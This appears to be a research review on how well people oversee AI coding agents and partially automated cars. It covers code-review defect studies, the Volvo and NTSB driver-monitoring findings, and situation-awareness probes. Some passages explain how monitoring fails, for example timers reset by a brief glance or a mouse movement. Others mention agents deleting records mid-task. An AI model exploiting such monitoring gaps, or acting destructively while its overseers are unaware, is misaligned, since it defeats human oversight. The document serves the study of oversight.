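The easiest defect was in a billing task, which asked for a function that calculates each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer who reruns the supplied example, or asks the agent to "check" the code, would probably see nothing wrong. Testing a cancelled charge is more sensible, because the requirements mention cancellations, but the faulty program handles those correctly. A charge of $50 followed by a refund of $50 would expose the defect, because the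 total should be zero but the program returns $50. The reviewer then has to realise that $50 is wrong, correct the refund rule and check the correction. Reading the code carefully could also reveal the mistake.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 cases through these steps.

| Step reached | All cases (71) | Share of previous step | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 92% | 33 | 32 |
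| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | 62% | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two more defects outside this sequence, at least one of them by inspecting the code directly.

That leaves 43 failures. In 6 of them, participants relied on the compulsory checks alone. In 23, more than half, they did only generic checks that weren't aimed at any particular problem. In 5 they tested a plausible risk that wasn't the actual problem, in 5 they had the evidence in front of them but didn't recognise it, and in 4 they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

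Requiring everyone to do some extra checking would have led participants to catch only two or three more defects, if they had done as well in those 6 cases as in the other 65. If they had tested something relevant in the 23 generic cases, and succeeded as often as in the 40 relevant ones, they would have caught about 15 more. The second estimate is probably optimistic, because people who can't think of a relevant test may also be worse at interpreting one.

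A manager who tracked only whether reviewers did extra checking would also have missed a large improvement. Participants did some extra checking in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, while the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

Relevant checking was a much better sign. Participants who did it fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of the other 31. But somebody has to read the messages and tests to decide what counts as relevant, and two researchers who independently classified a sample of them agreed on only 75%. The researchers also knew which defect each task contained. An auditor of ordinary work could judge whether a test addressed a requirement, but not whether it would have exposed an error nobody has found yet.

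### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Generic checking is common outside the laboratory too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at least weekly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They judge the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it.
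- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- When they don't know a library or language, they trust the agent.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", so a log of the review would look exemplary.

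Anyone who treated passing tests as proof would miss the silent defects in Dissanayake's study, and some participants did treat them that way despite the warning. One said they assumed the solution was correct once the test cases and the compulsory check had passed. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were aware of this risk, and one argued that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the test cases. That would have worked for the billing task if someone had written a test that included a refund. This approach makes whoever writes the tests responsible for oversight, so an auditor should assess how well that person can anticipate what might go wrong.

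Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because developers can't read everything an agent produces. This seems fair for a throwaway prototype, but whether the shortcuts are acceptable for a payment system depends on how many errors get through, which interviews can't measure.

The developers also did a good deal of oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, split large tasks into small ones and drafted plans with it. They rarely watched it work. A quick review may therefore follow an hour of careful preparation that does not appear in any review log. This preparation reduces the number of errors that reach the reviewer, but it is not evidence that the reviewer would catch the rest.

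### Confidence

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that rechecked only work that reviewers rated 3 or lower would have found the other 9. Confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect than when they had not, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. On the hardest task, which 11 of 12 people got wrong, confidence averaged 4.08.

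Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found much the same in a larger group. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, which is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. About half the assertions were wrong. The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Nine in ten of the programmers who saw one wrong assertion, about a function that finds the elements two lists share, accepted it.

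Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgment. Programmers were more confident with an incomplete comment describing an assertion than with no comment, but less accurate than with a precise comment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned display for reviewing an agent's work made people faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

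Reviewers' confidence may mostly reflect what they believed before they started checking. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers about using and checking AI-written code. Just over half described running the code, while fewer than 3% mentioned a proper test suite and 2% a review by a colleague. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation barely correlated with how many kinds of check they reported (0.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30).

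These correlations are modest and based on self-reports, and the survey could not show whether any of the code was correct. But if confidence comes largely from trust in the tool and in oneself, a reviewer will feel about as sure as usual when the tool gets something wrong.

### Thoroughness, compared with the same person's usual rating

Thoroughness ratings distinguished caught defects from missed ones better than confidence ratings did. They averaged 4.14 when participants caught the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Ten of the sixteen rated themselves more thorough on that task, and one rated themselves less thorough.

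When participants rated their own thoroughness higher than they usually did, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not reliably spend more time or run more code. A 4 from someone who nearly always answers 5 may therefore be more worrying than a 3 from someone who always answers 3.

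However, participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so they may have rated themselves as thorough partly because they had found a defect. In that case, the ratings would be less useful for predicting who will catch the next one. Self-ratings of situation awareness have a related weakness, because people can't account for what they never noticed. Reviewers would probably also rate themselves less honestly if managers used the ratings to judge them.

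### Time on task and pauses

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This is one of the clearest differences in the study, but it is hard to interpret because the longer time includes repairing the defect. Someone who found the defect after five minutes and fixed it in six would have a total of eleven minutes, even though they searched no longer than the average participant who missed it.

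The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues avoids this problem because the programmers had nothing to repair. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. That is 27% longer, compared with 86% in Dissanayake's study, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to repairs.

Even the 27% difference may partly result from noticing the error. Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning while judging assertions, and those who thought one was wrong often worked through a counterexample to confirm it, which takes extra time. The difference also appeared only for wrong assertions. For correct ones, right and wrong answers took about the same time, so an auditor who doesn't know which outputs contain errors can't infer much from a review of 100 seconds.

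Review times are even less reliable when compared across different tasks. Participants in Dissanayake's study spent 8.7 minutes on the hardest silent defect and caught it once in 12 cases. They spent 6.1 minutes on the billing defect and caught it 9 times in 12. The hardest defect was in a program for merging overlapping class times, which also merged back-to-back classes. More time doesn't help much if the reviewer never thinks to test a class that ends at ten with another that starts at ten.

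Pauses in typing seem to be somewhat useful for telling whether a reviewer has caught a defect. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they caught the defect, and for 43% where they missed it. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two. The extra pauses may reflect reading and thinking, but they may also reflect waiting for the agent to repair a defect. Either way, an organisation that monitors typing to check that its reviewers are working could easily penalise the better ones.

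In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how long people took before acting, which excludes time spent on repairs. They gave 55 programming students an assistant that suggested single lines of code and occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as a line that counts down where the student needs to count up. Students who spent longer on average looking at suggestions tended to accept fewer of the wrong ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.26).

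Accepting suggestions with the Tab key correlated much more strongly with accepting the wrong ones (0.73). Some of this follows from the definitions, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts all the bad ones. The correlation is still informative, because students could have accepted many good suggestions and rejected the planted ones. More surprisingly, students who ran their code more often also tended to accept more wrong suggestions. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some of them may have accepted code quickly and relied on running it to find mistakes. If so, running code often would be a sign of less careful reading.

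### Gaze and heart measures

Across all participants, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded fewer fixations, or moments when the eye rests on one spot, when reviewers caught a defect (147 a minute) than when they missed one (167 a minute). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about 7 more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. A rule that flagged reviewers for a high fixation rate would fit the pooled data but mislead an auditor about changes in the same person. After adjusting for time on task and other factors, the researchers could not establish a reliable relationship in either direction.

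Reviewers who look at work for longer don't necessarily find more faults, and carmakers face a similar problem when they monitor drivers' gaze. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by people. When a label said that an AI had generated part of the code, the practitioners looked at that part for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, didn't change. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

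They do cite earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues, who found that people who looked longer at the faulty lines found more bugs. Time spent on those lines is a more plausible indicator than a general fixation rate because it concerns the place where the error is. But auditors can use it only if they already know where the error is, which in practice means planting one.

The heart and breathing measures from the watch didn't differ reliably between catches and misses, or between correct and defective code. They showed participants becoming calmer as the session went on, probably because they were getting used to the laboratory.

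### Skill, practice and recent failures

Programming skill helped Dissanayake's participants catch silent defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, knowledge of Python or practice with assertions predicted accuracy. Skill may have mattered more in Dissanayake's study because participants could design and run their own tests, while Kaufman's programmers judged single lines of logic. Appointing senior programmers as overseers is probably sensible, but an organisation would still need to check how many defects they catch, since the advanced group missed 43%.

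Anthropic's study of permission prompts left open whether a few people catch nearly everything while the rest catch nothing. In Dissanayake's study, 35 people had a usable result on both silent defects. The published figures imply that 6 caught both, 16 caught one and 13 caught neither. If everyone had the same 39% chance of catching each defect, we would expect about 5, 17 and 13. The results therefore show no sign of a small group of reliable catchers, although two defects per person are too few to rule out moderate differences between people.

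Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 10 of 36 (28%) to 18 of 35 (51%). Everyone got this feedback, so there is no comparison group, and practice may explain some of the gain. Suspicion probably explains some too. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them expect "a trap" in the second round. Reviewers don't usually expect traps in ordinary work, so the first-round rate may be closer to how these people normally perform. Confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

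A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The obvious explanation is that a single success restored their trust in the agent.

But the 11 cases come from only six people, who always met the silent defect as the last task of the round. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed 14 of 36, or 39%. If the extra care had simply worn off, the six should have fixed about four of the 11. They did much worse, so tiredness, weaker skills or bad luck probably explain part of the gap. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, and they describe the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, an organisation that plants errors just after a well-publicised failure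 will test its reviewers when they are most alert and overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

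## What gaze and hands-on-wheel monitoring show in supervised driving

Gaze data is easier to interpret in supervised driving than in code review, because a driver should mostly be looking at the road ahead, while nobody knows in advance which line of code contains the error. In supervised driving, or partial (Level 2) automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Researchers have exposed monitored drivers to hazards that the car doesn't handle, so we can check whether the drivers who looked attentive were the ones who avoided a crash.

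### How driver monitoring works

According to *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Mercedes-Benz cars had an early form of driver monitoring in the 2000s that used steering behaviour to detect drowsiness. Other systems measure torque, the twisting force on the wheel, as a sign that the driver is holding it. But a driver can rest both hands on the wheel too lightly to register, or tug at it regularly out of habit. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers describe "nudging" the wheel to show that their hands are on it. One found it hard to do this without accidentally switching the automation off.

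Cameras can estimate head pose (the direction the face points) and gaze (the direction the eyes point). Head pose is cruder, because a driver can face the windscreen while looking down at a phone. Researchers often summarise gaze as the share of time a driver spends looking at the road straight ahead. This measures how much the driver looks at the road, but not whether they have noticed what is there or know what to do about it.

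When sensor readings suggest that the driver has disengaged, the system usually first shows a message on the dashboard. If the driver doesn't respond, it adds a sound and may eventually slow the car or switch off the automation.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how well this works with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. Each supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes on a test track in Sweden while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The automation drove almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, leaving the driver about three seconds to avoid it. The object, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car, had also been briefly visible more than ten seconds before the driver reached it.

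In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers got short instructions and no reminders, and the car braked automatically for an object. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once during the drive. One driver was asleep when the car braked.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, but the 76 drivers had much more help. Sixteen read a two-page manual about their role and the car's limits. The other 60 took a half-hour class, which warned them that the car didn't detect objects on the road. A researcher watched each driver's face on video and triggered a reminder if they looked away for too long, in a single glance or in total over a longer period. Half the drivers who took the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message after five seconds without touching it and a sound after ten.

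The reminders increased the share of time drivers spent looking at the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the object, it was 93%, compared with 76% in the first experiment. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object.

| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
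| Class | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers and found that all but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

Having to hold the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who took the same class without that requirement, and they didn't start steering any earlier. The groups were small, though, so these results are compatible with a true reduction of 15 percentage points in the crash rate. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that holding the wheel might help in other situations, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

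Hands on the wheel were a much better sign that a driver would avoid the bag when drivers could choose where to put their hands. Of the 16 who read the manual and had that choice, all 11 who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the 5 who hit it did. For these drivers, reaching for the wheel was part of deciding to steer. But of the 9 drivers who crashed despite being required to keep their hands on the wheel, 7 already had them there 15 seconds before the collision. Because holding the wheel was compulsory, drivers did it whether or not they were ready to act.

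None of the three experiments had people drive into the same situation manually, so they don't show how many of the crashes were due to the automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, made that comparison. Drivers supervising the automation first looked at hazards at about the same time as manual drivers, apart from one result that may be due to chance. But they started to steer or brake significantly later than the manual drivers.

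### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectation that the car would avoid the object, which they could see. They say many realised too late that it wouldn't. One driver recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, contrary to their instructions.

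The timing of the drivers' reactions supports this. Pipkorn and colleagues noted when each driver first seemed surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who said they had trusted the car to handle the situation seemed surprised at about the same time as those who had not, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the trusting drivers typically started steering 1.1 seconds before they reached it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds. All 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust.

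That result probably overstates how useful trust is as a predictor, because the researchers asked about it after the event. Drivers who had just swerved around a garbage bag were unlikely to report complete trust in the car to avoid it, while those who had just hit it might well have explained the crash to themselves as a result of trusting the car. A questionnaire before the drive could be much less informative. Even in these results, more than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object.

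Expectation may not explain every crash. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the object until the car in front swerved, although their eyes were on the road when the object first came into view. If they remember correctly, they lost several seconds by failing to notice something they were facing, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues consider this explanation but think it more likely that the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly. Both may have happened, and in either case a camera would have recorded these drivers as attentive.

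The test setting may also have made drivers less inclined to act. Two said they had decided not to intervene, and some remarked that hitting the object in a controlled test probably wouldn't be dangerous. On a public road, a crash would be more dangerous, but drivers may also have spent months, rather than half an hour, with a system that rarely fails. The 28% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for ordinary driving.

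The class made discouragingly little difference. Sixteen of the 60 drivers who took it crashed (27%), compared with 5 of the 16 who only read the manual (31%). Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving outweighed what people had learned about the car's limits. Seeing the automation make a mistake didn't solve the problem either. Halfway through the drive, the 16 drivers who only read the manual had experienced the car drifting out of its lane, and 6 of them did nothing about it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. Perhaps they had regained their trust by then, or perhaps they learned nothing from the drift about how the car would respond to an obstacle.

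### Signs earlier in the drive

Gaze helped predict crashes in these experiments. Of the 60 drivers who took the class, 17 glanced away from the road between five and ten seconds before reaching the object, and 9 of them (53%) crashed. Of the 43 who did not glance away in that period, 7 (16%) crashed. This large difference is a good reason to collect gaze data, but the absence of such a glance does not prove that a driver is ready to intervene.

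Drivers' behaviour over the whole half hour seems to be even more informative. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the complete drives of 54 of the participants and found three patterns associated with crashing: spending too little time looking at the road, keeping gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to the attention reminders. An algorithm that combined measures of all three was very good at separating the drivers who crashed from those who didn't.

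These findings are compatible with drivers crashing while looking straight at the object. The reminders could bring people's eyes back to the road for the crucial few seconds without changing how they had supervised the car for the previous half hour. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the drivers who crashed showed low attention to the road, the most common of the three patterns.

The second pattern is a problem for any rule that sets a minimum time for looking at the road, because a driver who stares blankly ahead would easily meet it. The third involves reminders, which call for a response, so the time a driver takes to respond is a crude test of readiness. Monitoring systems that issue reminders could record these times at almost no extra cost.

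The algorithm would probably do less well on drivers outside the study. Tivesten and colleagues developed it from a few dozen people in a single scenario, and with so few crashes, some of the measures may have separated the two groups by chance. They propose running it in real time and restricting or switching off the automation for drivers who seem disengaged. A trial of this proposal would need to count both how many crashes it prevents and how many attentive drivers it interrupts.

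### Signals from the body

Sensors can also measure the driver's internal state. Sweat changes how well skin conducts electricity, which gives a measure of arousal. Variation in the time between heartbeats can reflect stress and mental effort. A sensor on the forehead can use light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which usually rises with mental effort.

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) used all three on 38 drivers in a simulator. Each driver went through six takeovers, in which a recorded voice asked them to take control because of a hazard ahead. In half, a pedestrian had walked into the road, and in the other half, a stopped or crashed vehicle was blocking a lane. Before the request, the drivers had been supervising with nothing else to do, having a conversation or doing a memory task.

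The time drivers took to get clear of a hazard after first touching the controls depended much more on the hazard than on what they had been doing. With no other task, they took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds for the vehicle. The conversation and the memory task had no reliable effect on these times. A longer time isn't necessarily worse, since a sensible driver may wait for a pedestrian. The pedestrian also came earlier in the session than the vehicle, so practice could explain some of the difference.

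The body signals did not follow the same pattern. None differed clearly between the two hazards, and the differences between tasks were often the opposite of what the researchers expected. With the memory task, drivers rated mental demand about a third lower than with no extra task, and they had fewer skin responses. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car with nothing else to do may itself be demanding. That is plausible, but the number of skin responses per minute did not reliably change, so some shorter recordings may partly explain the lower count.

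Their results don't yet support their conclusion that monitoring systems should combine several kinds of sensor. They compared averages between conditions and didn't test whether drivers with unusual heart or skin readings went on to take over badly. The takeover request also told drivers when to act, so the study can't show whether any of the signals would identify a driver who misses a failure that comes with no warning. The study does give a reason to doubt any readiness score that depends only on the driver, because the same person can be ready for a stopped car but struggle with a pedestrian.

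### What investigators and rules accept as engagement

On 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driving system, hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. Eight days later, another hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia. Three people died in the two crashes. In both, neither the driver nor the Ford braked or steered before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each case, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, much as the lead car did on Volvo's test track.

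These drivers were less attentive than Volvo's. The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired, was probably using a phone and was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. A monitoring system should be able to detect at least the distraction, but the NTSB found two weaknesses in Ford's.

A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. If a system warns drivers after five seconds of looking away, someone who repeatedly looks at a screen for four and a half seconds and then at the road for half a second could spend 90% of the journey looking away without getting a warning. The NTSB wants systems to evaluate patterns of glances over longer periods. The camera also could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object held in front of it, so a driver could hold a phone in the line of sight and appear attentive.

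Both weaknesses are worth fixing, but the Volvo experiments suggest that much of the problem would remain. The reminders in those experiments were already based on glances over a longer period, and a person watching the video decided when to trigger them, yet more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. According to CBT News, the NTSB concluded that the two Ford crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise.

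The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB is calling for one. It notes that two car safety raters, the European New Car Assessment Programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, already use stricter tests. Pipkorn and colleagues describe older European rules, from 2017, that let a driver take both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. The drivers who hit a garbage bag with their hands on the wheel would have complied with these rules.

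Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation in September 2026 into openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their own cars. The investigation followed five crashes into stopped vehicles that together killed three people and injured eleven. Opening an investigation doesn't establish what the drivers were looking at, or whether better monitoring would have helped.

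### From drivers to people who supervise software

The lesson about expectations probably applies to software too. A programmer who believes that an agent always asks before it deletes a database will read "deleting old records" on the screen and wait for the agent to ask, even though it is already deleting them. An auditor could ask overseers which errors they expect the system to prevent and compare their answers with what it actually prevents. The Volvo results suggest asking again after people have used the system for a while, since those who answer correctly at the end of training may answer differently after the system has performed well for a long time.

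The weaknesses in Ford's monitoring also have close equivalents in office software. A timer that resets whenever the mouse moves will count someone as active if they move it once a minute. A camera can show that a reviewer is facing the screen, but not whether they are reading the agent's output or the news. If managers require every reviewer to open each file or run one test, these actions may become much less informative, as hands on the wheel did.

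But a driver who sees another car in the lane already knows not to hit it, and only has to realise that the automation won't stop. A code reviewer can look straight at a faulty line, expecting to find errors, and still not recognise that it is wrong. Correcting mistaken expectations would therefore probably help drivers more than code reviewers.

A reviewer of an AI agent's work may also have more time than these drivers did. The drivers had about three seconds after the car in front swerved, and many of those who crashed did eventually realise that they had to act. A reviewer with an hour can recover from the same mistake, provided the agent's work has no effect until the review is finished.

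Inaction can also have opposite effects, since a driver who does nothing lets the car continue into the obstacle, whereas a reviewer who ignores an approval prompt keeps the agent waiting. A reviewer's misplaced trust would show up as a quick approval instead. The driving studies more closely resemble overseeing agents that run without asking for approval, where the overseer has to notice a problem and interrupt. There, a log showing that the overseer was watching the screen is weak evidence that they would intervene, much like a video of a driver watching the road.

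## Testing awareness with questions during the task

Asking someone who is watching a screen what is going on is the most direct way to find out whether they know. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers with awareness probes, which are factual questions about the current situation that a tester asks during the task and scores for accuracy.

Most of these researchers use a model by the engineer Mica Endsley, which divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 (perception) is noticing the relevant facts, level 2 (comprehension) is understanding what they mean for the task, and level 3 (projection) is anticipating what will happen next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates the levels with an air traffic controller, who has to know where each aircraft is, understand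 where it is heading and work out whether its path will cross another's. A controller could know every aircraft's position and still not realise that two are about to meet.

What an overseer needs to be aware of depends on the job. Someone overseeing an AI agent can safely ignore most of the files it opens, but needs to know when it is about to delete the only copy of a file. Anticipating the deletion leaves more time to prevent it.

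People who only watch a system seem to know much less about it than people who operate it. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) had volunteers perform simulated cockpit tasks at three levels of difficulty and also just monitor the automation. Their awareness scores were about half as high when monitoring as when performing the tasks. Green and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Endsley in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. This supports Bainbridge's worry that operators who only watch lose track of the process.

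Too much work can also lower awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose. But for 30% of them, awareness didn't correlate with either measure of workload. An auditor should therefore test overseers individually, at their normal workload. Results from a quiet session with one agent may be misleading if the overseer usually supervises ten.

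### Pausing the task

Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which she introduced in 1988. It works like this:

1. Interview people who know the job, and list its goals, the decisions it involves and the facts that each decision depends on.
2. Turn those facts into questions at each of the three levels.
3. Run the task in a simulator and freeze it at moments the person can't predict.
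4. Blank the displays and ask a selection of the questions.
5. Score the answers against the simulator's record of what was true at that moment.

Pausing the task at random times stops people from preparing for a pause, and blanking the display stops them from reading off the answers. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens et al., 2026) examines 14 earlier reviews covering 38 measurement tools and recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, provided testers follow the published procedure. Testers should give people three to five practice runs first. In the test itself, they should wait at least three minutes before the first pause, leave three to six minutes between pauses and keep each pause under two minutes. They should ask roughly 10 to 15 questions per pause and keep the scores for the three levels of awareness separate.

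The answers can be scored objectively, but the choice of questions depends on the judgment of experts. If those experts never thought about backups, an overseer could get a perfect score without knowing that the agent can delete them. Moens and colleagues also suspect that the questions in published studies are better than the ones people write in practice. If so, the published evidence overstates how well the method works.

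The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised an older objection, that the questions may change what people know. Endsley found 11 studies that checked whether SAGAT's pauses harmed performance or raised workload, and none found that they did. But this doesn't answer the objection. An overseer who has just answered a question about which database the agent is using will probably keep track of that from then on, and so do better on the test than at work.

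A large bank of questions makes it harder for participants to guess which ones will come up. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) wrote 91 yes-or-no questions about a simulated cockpit and drew 18 at random for each pause.

### Asking without a pause

Real-time probes are questions that the tester asks while the work continues. They are useful when the work can't be paused, as with an aircraft in flight, or when an organisation may not want to pause it, as with a live AI system. A colleague can also ask them as a normal part of the job, for example by calling to ask which customers a change will affect.

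The best-known real-time method is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The tester signals that a question is waiting, and the person accepts it when they have a spare moment. The score depends on how quickly the person answers correctly. The displays stay on, so someone who doesn't remember a fact but knows exactly where to find it can still do well. This seems fair for overseers because they normally work with their screens on.

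SPAM's weakness is that people choose when to answer. Someone who was overwhelmed for ten minutes and then answered in three seconds would look well informed, but might have missed what happened in those ten minutes. Recording how long people take to accept a question would at least reveal the delay. Endsley also found that SPAM scores correlate with workload, and that the method harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies.

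### Asking people to rate themselves

Self-ratings are much cheaper, because the same questions suit any job. The most popular scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. After the task, people rate ten aspects of it from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, give the formula:

SART = U − (D − S)

U is understanding, the sum of the ratings for the quantity of information, its quality and the person's familiarity with the situation. D is the demand on attention, the sum of the ratings for instability, complexity and variability. S is the supply of attention, the sum of the ratings for arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. The total ranges from −14 to 46.

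None of the ten ratings requires the person to get a fact right. Suppose an overseer hasn't noticed that an agent is deleting customer records. The session seems calm and simple, so they give each demand item a 2, each understanding item a 6 and each supply item a 5. Their score is 18 − (6 − 20) = 32, well above the middle of the scale. If they had noticed the deletions, they would have found the session less stable and more complex, and might well have scored lower.

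Endsley compared self-ratings with probes in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*. Some studies found a moderate correlation between probe scores and SART, a self-rating scale, but most found no significant correlation. She argues that self-ratings mainly reflect workload and how confident people are in their awareness. Ratings given after the task may also reflect how well it went, and the thoroughness ratings in Dissanayake's study of code review have the same problem.

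Self-ratings sometimes correlate with probe scores. Wattearachchi and colleagues used both measures with 31 people who guided a simulated swarm of 20 robots towards a target and marked hazards for it to avoid. Probe scores correlated with SART scores and with performance. But performance improved from one attempt to the next while awareness stayed about the same, so the participants must have been getting better at something else, such as using the controls.

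### An example with an AI agent

This invented example shows how an auditor might use probes with someone who supervises an AI agent. The agent moves customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies the records in batches, checks each batch and deletes the originals. The overseer watches a log of the agent's actions and can stop it at any time.

The auditor uses recordings of earlier runs, which the overseer watches as though they were live. Because the auditor already knows what happened next in a recording, questions about the future are easier to score than with a live agent, which might do something different after each pause. The auditor pauses the recordings 20 times over several sessions. At each pause, the auditor blanks the screen and asks one question per level, mixed with questions on other subjects.

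| Level | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is the agent working in the live database? | 18 of 20 |
| Comprehension | If the agent stopped now, would every customer record still exist somewhere? | 11 of 20 |
| Projection | Will the agent delete any original records in the next five minutes? | 10 of 20 |

Someone who guesses will get about half of these questions right, as long as "yes" is the true answer about half the time. If an overseer knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, this overseer knew the answers to about 80% of the perception questions, 10% of the comprehension questions and none of the projection questions. Combining all 60 answers would give a mediocre 65%, without showing that the problem is in comprehension and projection.

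The overseer can see where the agent is working but doesn't seem to understand what its actions have done to the records. Grigorev was in a similar position when he approved the "destroy" command without knowing what it would destroy. Training might help, and so might a display of how many records exist in only one place.

If the perception score had been low, the auditor should first have checked whether the database's name was on the screen before the pause. If it wasn't, the display would have been at fault. If it was, the overseer might have been looking elsewhere or watching too many agents at once.

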